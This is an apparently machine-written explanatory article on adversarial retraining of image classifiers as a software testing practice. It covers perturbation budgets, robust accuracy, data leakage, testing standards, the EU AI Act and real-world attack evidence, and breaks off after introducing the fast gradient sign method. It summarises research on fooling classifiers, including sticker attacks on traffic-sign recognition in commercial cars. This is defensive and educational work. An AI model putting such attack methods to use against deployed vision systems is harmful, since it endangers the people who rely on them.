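# Adversarial retraining of image classifiers as a software testing practice

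## Image classifiers, small perturbations and robust accuracy

Adversarial retraining is a way to test and improve image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. A tester alters pictures too slightly for a person to notice, finds altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong, trains the classifier further on data that include them, and tests it again. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán et al., 2023) describes the retraining as part of the software testing process. Most of the classifiers involved are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify an image by passing learned filters over it in successive layers.

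### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits uses greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image has 784 numbers. The ten-class CIFAR-10 collection uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each has 3,072 numbers because every pixel needs separate values for red, green and blue. Testers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1.

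A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the same weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives large sums wherever the image has one. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each sum; the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes the standard design, in which these layers extract features and a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, converts the features into class probabilities.

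The classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. If the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the label is "cat".

Training sets the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many batches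 of labelled images. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first. It can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels, which shows a tester which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss. Many attacks, the algorithms that search for misclassified pictures, use this pixel gradient.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

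An adversarial input is an image altered slightly and on purpose so that a network misclassifies it, though its true label is unchanged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that deep networks are vulnerable to such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping all pixel values in range. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They made AlexNet, a prominent CNN of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called these images "adversarial examples", but the software testing literature often uses "adversarial inputs".

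Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small two-layer network to 0% accuracy with an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify only 5% of the images.

"Slightly" needs a number, and testers supply one with a norm, a rule that condenses all the pixel changes into a single size. Two norms do most of the work:

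- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. It puts no limit on how many values may change.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the square root.

Changing all 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change of size 0.1 in the L∞ norm and 2.8 in the L2 norm. Changing only one pixel value by 0.9 produces a change of size 0.9 in both norms. The first change is smaller in L∞ but larger in L2, so a claim that a network withstands "small" changes means little unless the reader knows the norm.

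The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change that the test allows under the stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, uses budgets that were already customary in the field. For CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the L∞ budget is 4/255. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each by less than 1%.

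Researchers chose these limits so that no change within them should alter the true label. This is an assumption about human sight, which norms approximate only roughly. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can exceed all of these limits, although nobody would call it a different picture. Croce and colleagues therefore regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

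### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and in every altered version within the budget. An image that the network gets wrong unaltered counts toward neither, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

Testers cannot try every altered version of an image. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known. Testers instead run an attack and count an image as robust if the attack fails to find an adversarial input for it. Suppose that a network classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 500 of the 920. Clean accuracy is 92% and measured robust accuracy is 42%. If a better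 attack then breaks 80 more, measured robust accuracy drops to 34%, although the network has not changed. Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true figure, and how close it is depends on the strength of the attack. Certification methods, which prove that no adversarial input exists within the budget, give a lower bound that is often much too low.

From here on, robust accuracy means the measured share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack on that network. The attack must target the same network because images that fool one network may not fool another.

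A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the L∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust of the four networks they illustrate side by side reaches a robust accuracy of 71.07%. A tester who measured only clean accuracy would miss these differences in robustness, while one who measured only robust accuracy could miss a loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses both figures from the RobustBench leaderboard for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models to study how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

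### How many small changes add up

A change of a few brightness steps can overturn a classification that looked safe. Much of the reason is visible in a linear classifier, the simplest kind. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The classifier multiplies each of a picture's 784 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the picture "seven" if the total is positive and "three" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.05 or -0.05. For one picture of a seven, the total is 3.0. This is the picture's margin, the distance between its total and zero, where the label changes.

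If each pixel with a positive weight is lowered by 0.1 and each pixel with a negative weight is raised by 0.1, each change reduces the total by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. (This assumes that no pixel goes past the end of its range.) Together, the 784 changes reduce the total by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. It falls from 3.0 to −0.92, and the label becomes "three".

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel. The typical movement is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, and flipping the label would take a sum more than twenty times that size. The total from coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the typical total from random changes grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The ratio between the two totals is 28 for this picture and would be about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

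Whether this picture passes the test depends on ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel. The label flips when ε exceeds about 0.077, so the picture passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the score can change by up to ε × m × n. This maximum grows with n, while the L∞ size of the input change stays at ε. They also tested a logistic regression that told handwritten MNIST threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That ε is large, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

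CNNs are not linear, so the example does not fully apply to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined together, and they computed exactly which pieces lie on the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear explanation held strictly, both images would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The slope changed so much that the gradient at the original image was a poor estimate of the gradient along the rest of the line, with an average error above 250%.

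Nonlinear networks can be vulnerable too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that CNNs with random weights have adversarial inputs at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image and d is the number of input values. A single gradient step finds one with high probability. For the core of the proof, suppose that the score is at most a in absolute value, that its gradient at the image has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 within that distance, so following it downhill for 2a/C lowers a positive score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to make it negative. The hard part is showing that a large random CNN meets these conditions.

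The slope stays nearly constant in one study and varies wildly in the other, but the results are compatible because the studies concern different networks. The theorem covers untrained networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and requires a large input, while the measurements come from trained ReLU networks. The combined effect of many small changes still explains how a tiny perturbation can have a large effect, but not why training leaves a network so sensitive in particular directions.

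Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues attribute them to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat" span about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural images of a class span roughly 20. Any image is therefore close to one that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, a correlation that fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that networks pack more features into their layers than the layers have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. They also state that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. Testers have proceeded without one because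 they can find and count failures without knowing what causes them.

### The vocabulary of software testing

Software engineers had terms for failures long before neural networks, and the rest of the subject uses them. A test case is an input and the result the program should give, which for a classifier means an image and its correct label. The test oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine the correct result. A failure is an observed wrong result, here a misclassification. A fault is the defect in the program that causes the failure, such as a mistaken line of code. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that the change has not broken something that used to work.

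Software tests need an oracle, which gives the correct answer for each input, but Durán et al. point out that for deep learning systems this answer is often unknown. For example, nobody has labelled the millions of pictures that a camera may deliver. Adversarial inputs avoid this problem without new labelling. The tester starts with a labelled image, changes it within the budget and keeps the original label. The budget must be small enough that the label stays correct. If a change turns a three into something a person would read as an eight, the oracle is wrong and the failure is spurious.

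Faults are harder to locate in an image classifier than in conventional software, because a misclassification results from a very large number of learned weights, not a faulty line of code. Engineers also dispute whether an adversarial input reveals a fault at all. Regression testing applies directly to classifiers, since retraining can change every weight at once. A network that learns to classify the altered images correctly may start to misclassify some ordinary ones. A test input that the old network classified correctly and the new one misclassifies is called a negative flip.

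### Keeping the data apart

A network can do well on images it has trained on and badly on new ones, so its accuracy on familiar images is a poor guide to its accuracy in general. Testers who retrain a network need four separate sets of images. The training set is used to fit the original weights. The validation set is used to choose between alternatives, such as how long to train or which of several retrained networks to keep. The repair set contains the images used for retraining, including adversarial ones. The test set is used only for the final measurement.

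Repair data and test data are the easiest to mix up, because the search for failures often begins with the test set. Among the earlier studies that Durán et al. tabulate, one by Feng and colleagues retrained on 1% to 10% of an adversarial test set, and one by Weiss and Tonella retrained on 10% or 20% of one half of a test set. Data used for repair must be excluded from the final score. If a network with 40% accuracy on an adversarial test set is retrained on a tenth of that set, and it memorises those images but improves on no others, its accuracy on the full set rises to 46% through memorisation alone.

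Leakage between the repair data and the test data is harder to spot when the images are altered copies. Two adversarial versions of one photograph differ by only a few brightness steps, so if one is used for repair and the other for testing, the network has in effect trained on the test image. Dividing the original photographs between the two sets before altering them avoids this.

If someone retrains ten networks and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck. Making such choices with separate validation data helps prevent this. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the number of training rounds by the error on adversarial validation images. They then trained again on all 60,000 training images for that many rounds and measured the reported error on the separate test set.

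With the terms and the data sets in place, the testing cycle has five steps:

1. Require: state the norm, the budget and the accuracy that the network must reach.
2. Generate: search within the budget for inputs that the network misclassifies.
3. Select: choose which inputs are worth retraining on.
4. Retrain: train the network again on data that include them.
5. Retest: attack the new network afresh, and check that it still handles ordinary images.

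## Why retraining is counted as part of testing

Retraining changes the network under test. In most software projects, that alone would put it outside testing, because testers report failures and programmers repair the code. The case for treating image classifiers differently starts from the fact that their behaviour comes from training.

### From a failing test to a retrained network

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. In machine learning, training infers the rules from data, as *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) points out. This difference matters when a test fails. If a payroll program underpays overtime, a programmer can trace the calculation to the line that contains the mistake, but when a classifier labels a slightly altered picture of a cat "truck", every line of its code may be correct. According to *Taxonomy of Real Faults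 in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), the decision logic depends on the training and on the structure of the network, such as its number of layers, as well as on source code.

The cause could therefore be too few images of certain kinds, wrong labels, a poorly chosen architecture or a bug in the code that prepares the images. Ben Braiek and Khomh calculate that n possible faults in the data and m in the model give n × m combinations to investigate. Ten possible data faults and eight possible model faults would make 80 combinations, not counting coding errors.

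When a payroll program fails a test, a programmer still has to write the repair. A misclassified image with its correct label already has the form of a training example, so developers can retrain the classifier on it without first finding out which weights were responsible. In 2017, for instance, Pei and colleagues retrained networks on 100 error-inducing inputs found by their testing tool, DeepXplore.

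Engineers also retrain models to fix failures unrelated to attacks. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports one researcher's account of a model that was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. Because of this failure, the researcher looked for datasets with many such names and retrained the model on them.

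Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues note in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) that fixing a network usually involves retraining, which does not always correct the defect. Retraining can also introduce new errors. Even a change of random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, can produce a network with errors that the old one did not make. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) reports an average regression rate of 1.53% in this situation, which its proposed method reduced to 0.69%. The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

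An average can hide this damage. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and retraining corrects 100 errors but introduces 60 new ones, which are negative flips. Accuracy still rises from 90% to 90.4%. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish between a repair that does not lower overall accuracy and one that causes no negative flips in the class under repair, and they report that different customers ask for different levels. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains why individual flips can matter more than the average. Doctors who have learned where a diagnostic system errs may keep trusting it in cases that the updated version gets wrong.

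A tester who finds adversarial inputs can thus use them to repair the classifier, which then needs another round of tests. This supports the view of Durán et al. that retraining is part of testing. They call retraining necessary in their abstract, but in their introduction they call it one way to counteract the vulnerability. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a team could also edit the weights or add a patch.

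Retraining is counted as part of testing because, with classifiers in particular, the same search produces both the evidence of failure and the data for the repair. A tester who chooses which images to generate and label is therefore also choosing what the network will be trained on next. The need to retest after a repair would not be enough reason, since a patched payroll program needs retesting too.

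### Testing standards and the EU AI Act

Official documents on testing AI support parts of this argument, but none of the main ones makes adversarial retraining compulsory.

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which writes syllabuses and exams for software testers, has come closest to the position of Durán et al. Version 1.0 of its AI testing syllabus, from 2021, includes adversarial retraining in its definition of adversarial testing. It describes attacking a model to find its vulnerabilities, then adding the adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them.

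ISTQB released version 2.0 of the *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) on 17 April 2026. The announcement lists adversarial testing under model testing, alongside techniques such as drift testing, which checks whether the data a system receives have shifted away from its training data. The syllabus sets out what candidates must know for a voluntary certificate and does not require companies to test or retrain anything.

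In 2020, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, guidelines on testing AI-based systems. The guidelines define adversarial testing as an attempt to create and run adversarial examples to identify defects in a machine learning model. This definition covers searching for failures but not repairing them. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have since moved the subject to a new series, ISO/IEC 42119, and published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, as a technical specification in 2025. A technical specification can contain requirements, but they bind only those who choose to follow it or are required to by contract.

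Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. Their security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe a norm, perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or method, so a provider might retrain the network, screen its inputs or send doubtful cases to a person, provided that the result is appropriate to the risk.

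Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. One stated purpose is to identify the most suitable risk management measures, so the Act links testing to remedies without calling the remedy a test. Its counterpart to retesting is the new conformity assessment that Article 43 requires if retraining amounts to a substantial modification of a system already on the market. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

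These duties do not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

### Testing and debugging

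Testers have long distinguished finding failures from removing their causes, and ISTQB's own general Foundation Level syllabus treats testing and debugging as separate activities. Testing triggers a failure, debugging finds, analyses and eliminates the cause, and further tests check that the fix worked and that nothing else broke. By this standard, retraining is debugging or a substitute for it, and calling it testing blurs the two activities.

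One reason is that testing and repair are hard to separate in a neural network. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) defines a bug as the cause of a failure and hence the place to correct it. When an adversarial input causes a failure, it may be impossible to identify that place until a correction has worked. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about a faulty computer vision model and found that they often used retraining to test a suspected cause, by making a correction and checking for an improvement. For example, if they thought a network had seen too few unusual beds, they could add pictures of such beds and train it again. Only three of the 18 tested their suspicions by other means, such as masking part of an image to see whether the prediction changed.

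That describes practice accurately but does not fully answer the objection. An improvement after retraining is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the additional pictures may help for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. Balayn and colleagues themselves think direct checks would probably be more efficient than retraining a model for every hypothesis.

Retraining a network and estimating its failure rate should also be kept apart for a practical reason, since they call for different inputs. Suppose a tester picks the 100 images about which a network is least certain and finds that it misclassifies 50 of them. These images may be excellent for retraining, but the tester can learn almost nothing from them about how often the network fails in general, because that requires a representative sample.

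Retraining on an image also limits its later use as a test. A programmer who repairs a payroll program can keep the failed test and run it after every later change. A tester can likewise use a retraining image to check whether later versions still classify it correctly, but needs other images to find out whether the repair generalises. "Testing" is a reasonable name for the whole cycle as long as the team keeps the scores on repair images separate from the scores on test images.

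### Whether adversarial inputs are bugs

Many software engineers assume that an adversarial input exposes a defect. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, call adversarial examples a typical and important type of defect in deep learning software. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had challenged this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that do help classify ordinary images, including patterns that people cannot see.

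The definitions are simplest with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to indicate the correct class. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an adversary alters every image, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A useful but non-robust feature helps the network classify ordinary images but leads to errors under attack.

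To show that networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, altered the image slightly to push the network's prediction towards that class, and replaced the true label with the target. For example, they labelled a picture of a cat altered towards "bird" as a bird, although a person would still see a cat. They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

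The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The network could not have learned this from the visible animals and vehicles, because the random targets had spread the cat pictures across all ten labels. The small perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of birds, trucks and the other classes.

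In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues moved all the pictures of a given class towards the same wrong class, so that a network that learned from what people see would give wrong answers on the ordinary test images. The network trained on these pictures still reached 43.7% accuracy on those images.

This suggests that testers will achieve little by fixing failures one at a time. If a faint pattern helps to identify birds throughout the training data, retraining on one altered cat labeled "cat" can correct the network's answer for that picture but does little to reduce its reliance on the pattern. An attacker can then add the pattern to another cat. To remove that reliance, the retraining data must make the pattern unreliable across many images, and probably must include new attacks as the network changes. Even if the engineers do this perfectly, clean accuracy may fall,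 because the pattern also helped the network classify ordinary pictures.

Some adversarial inputs do not fit this account because they exploit peculiarities of a single network, which is closer to what an engineer would call a bug. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he trained a new network on them with the target labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, it learned nothing useful about ordinary images. The experiments show that both kinds of input exist, but not how common each is among the failures that a given testing tool finds.

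Failures also differ in how easily a defence can stop them. Zhang and colleagues found that existing attacks mostly produced inputs for which the network's two highest class probabilities were close together. They then searched for adversarial inputs without this pattern. On one CIFAR-10 network, these unusual inputs got past a particular defence 97.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the usual ones. The comparison did not test retraining, but it suggests that retraining on the output of a single attack may not protect against other kinds of adversarial input.

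The dispute over the word "bug" affects testing less than it first appears to. In software engineering, a failure is a departure from a requirement. Suppose the requirement is that changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 must not change the label. If a cat image altered within that limit is classified as a bird, that is a failure whether the network used a real statistical pattern or an accident of its weights. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as human-centred, because people decide which patterns a network ought to ignore. Their result does undermine the idea that such a failure comes from a small, local fault that a tester can find and remove without changing anything else.

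### Robustness as a training objective

Many machine learning researchers build robustness into training from the start instead of waiting for a test to fail. The most direct method is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial inputs against the current weights at every step. From this perspective, adversarial retraining is a late fix for a network that was trained for the wrong goal.

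You et al. credit the AI community with new training algorithms and architectures. They distinguish this work from model fixing in software engineering, which starts with a given network and a set of its errors and tries to correct the faulty data, layers or neurons. Of the 36 fixing methods they collected, 72% had appeared at software engineering or formal methods venues. They expect that teams could combine the two approaches, but left this to future work.

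The objection is strongest when a team is designing a new classifier and already knows that it must withstand a stated budget. That team has little reason to train for clean accuracy alone and repair the result later. Other teams inherit a trained network, or learn of the requirement only after deployment, and must choose between repairing the network and training a new one. Robust training also does not remove the need for testing. Even the most robust of the four CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared failed on more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Its developers would still have to find those failures and decide whether to train further.

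### What practitioners do

Companies routinely retrain models in response to failures. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes the job of machine learning engineers as a continual loop of collecting and labelling data, experimenting to improve the model, evaluating it in stages and monitoring it in use. There is much less evidence that companies use the specialised repair methods from research or retrain specifically on adversarial inputs.

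*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on repair methods. It reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields about testing systems that keep changing. The difficulties it highlights include regression faults, collecting test data, and differences between a system's behaviour in offline tests and in live use. In their later comparison of 16 fixing methods, You and colleagues report that the interviews showed such methods were not used in industry.

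Developers did not trust the published results because researchers had evaluated their methods on different datasets and under different conditions. Some had also used part of the test set for the repair, or had measured success on the test set when they should have used validation data. The developers also feared that the methods improved predictions at the expense of robustness, fairness and consistency with the previous version. Better experiments could make the results more trustworthy, but the concern about side effects is harder to resolve because retraining may cause them even when the measurements are sound.

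*Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, based on 87 survey responses and interviews with seven senior practitioners, also lists regression in model performance as one of two major problems in running tests, along with entanglement among a system's components. Nakagawa and colleagues add that many customers are not IT experts and may expect a repaired network, like repaired conventional software, to still do everything it did correctly before.

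The interviews by Balayn and colleagues come closest to image classification. All 18 participants worked in industry or public organisations. The researchers gave each of them a model, supposedly left behind by an intern, that recognised rooms for blind users, and asked whether it was ready to deploy. Most focused on wrong predictions. Only a few raised other kinds of failure, such as unfairness or weakness against natural disturbances and adversarial attacks, and none used the debugging methods and tools proposed in research papers.

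The scenario weakens this evidence about attacks, because a system that helps blind people understand their homes has no obvious attacker. The participants also overlooked a problem that did fit the scenario. The training pictures were bright, professional ones from the web, whereas users would take their own at home. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience discussed looking for hidden failures of this kind only when the interviewers prompted them.

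Tools may be part of the reason. Zohra and Johnson conclude from their interviews that existing tools help people build and train networks but often don't help them understand why a network misbehaves. Their study is preliminary, and they interviewed only four academic researchers, one of whom also had industrial experience. The other interview studies also have small samples, so a reliable estimate of how many companies retrain on adversarial inputs would need a larger survey with direct questions about it.

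## Setting the requirement and generating adversarial test inputs

A testable robustness requirement states which changes to an image the network must withstand, how large they may be, what the attacker knows and how accurate the network must remain. A requirement that the network "be robust" cannot be tested, because it does not define failure. Security engineers call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model. According to Machado and colleagues, it covers the attacker's knowledge of the classifier, goal and method of attack.

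A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so it can compute the pixel gradient. A black-box attacker can at most send images to the network and see its outputs. The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report targeted attack results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. A success rate means little unless the tester says which of these it refers to.

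### A requirement for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car's software crops each road sign from the camera image and passes it, as a 32×32-pixel colour image, to a CNN that classifies it as one of 43 types of sign. A team could write the following requirement, in which the numbers are invented.

- **Changes:** any alteration of the pixel values by at most 8/255 under the L∞ norm, with all values kept in range.
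- **Attacker:** white-box and untargeted.
- **Attack:** projected gradient descent with 50 steps and five random starts, run against the exact network that will go into the car.
- **Robust accuracy:** at least 60% on 5,000 test signs, and at least 70% on a separate set of 1,000 stop signs.
- **Clean accuracy:** at least 98% on the same 5,000 signs.

The requirement specifies the attack because measured robust accuracy depends on it, and the number of images because a small sample leaves the result uncertain. With 5,000 signs, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured 61% would not show whether the network passes. The margin is about 2.8 points for the 1,000 stop signs, and would be 9 points with only 100.

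The budget is harder to justify, because the figure of 8/255 comes from custom in CIFAR-10 research and has no particular connection with roads. A team can at least survey people to find out what they notice at that size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives a design for such a survey, in which participants look at bird photographs, either unaltered or altered by 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and judge whether each one has been tampered with. However, a change to a stop sign can be plainly visible without making any driver doubt what the sign means.

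### Whether real attackers make small changes

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign usually cannot alter pixel values inside the car's camera, so it is easier to put stickers on the sign. They also have little reason to keep the change invisible. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out more generally that real adversaries need not limit themselves to imperceptible changes. For attacks that alter digital images, Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, propose criteria that include whether the altered image still works after compression and whether it gets past automatic detection and human inspection.

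Adversarial stickers work less reliably on real cars than on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sticker attacks on four commercial vehicle models. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars, using stickers designed on publicly available networks because the carmakers' own were secret. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public network and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car, so the low average does not show that every model is safe.

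Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the cars store detected signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore fool the network at every moment when a detection could occur. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden in only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed in 65% of approaches. A classifier's robust accuracy is therefore by itself a poor predictor of how often the whole car would fail.

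The assumption that attackers know the weights is also doubtful. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could access both the inputs and the model, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Black-box attackers often face query limits. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed any number, but only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks in most of the compared black-box papers needed.

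Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that were decades old. They argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intrusions. However, successful attacks may go unnoticed or unreported, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim. Findings about phishing pages and network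 traffic also may not carry over to classifiers of photographs.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented attacks, mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and notes that academics carried out some of them on real products without malice. These apparent counterexamples show that an attack is possible but not that anyone would want to carry it out.

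Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption by pointing out that an attacker with only query access can train a substitute network, attack that, and transfer the result. A simpler argument for testers is that if no permitted change fools the network, the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter. Assuming too much knowledge can therefore make the test too strict, but not too lenient. The perturbation budget can make it too lenient, because a sticker changes some pixels by far more than 8/255 and so falls outside the test. The team with the traffic-sign classifier should keep the small-norm requirement as a check on the network and write a separate one for stickers, dirt and glare. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, likewise regard pixel-level perturbations as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing,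 since cameras rarely produce them unless they malfunction.

### One step with the fast gradient sign method

With a norm and a budget in place, the tester needs an algorithm that searches within them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the whole L∞ budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the pixel gradient. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

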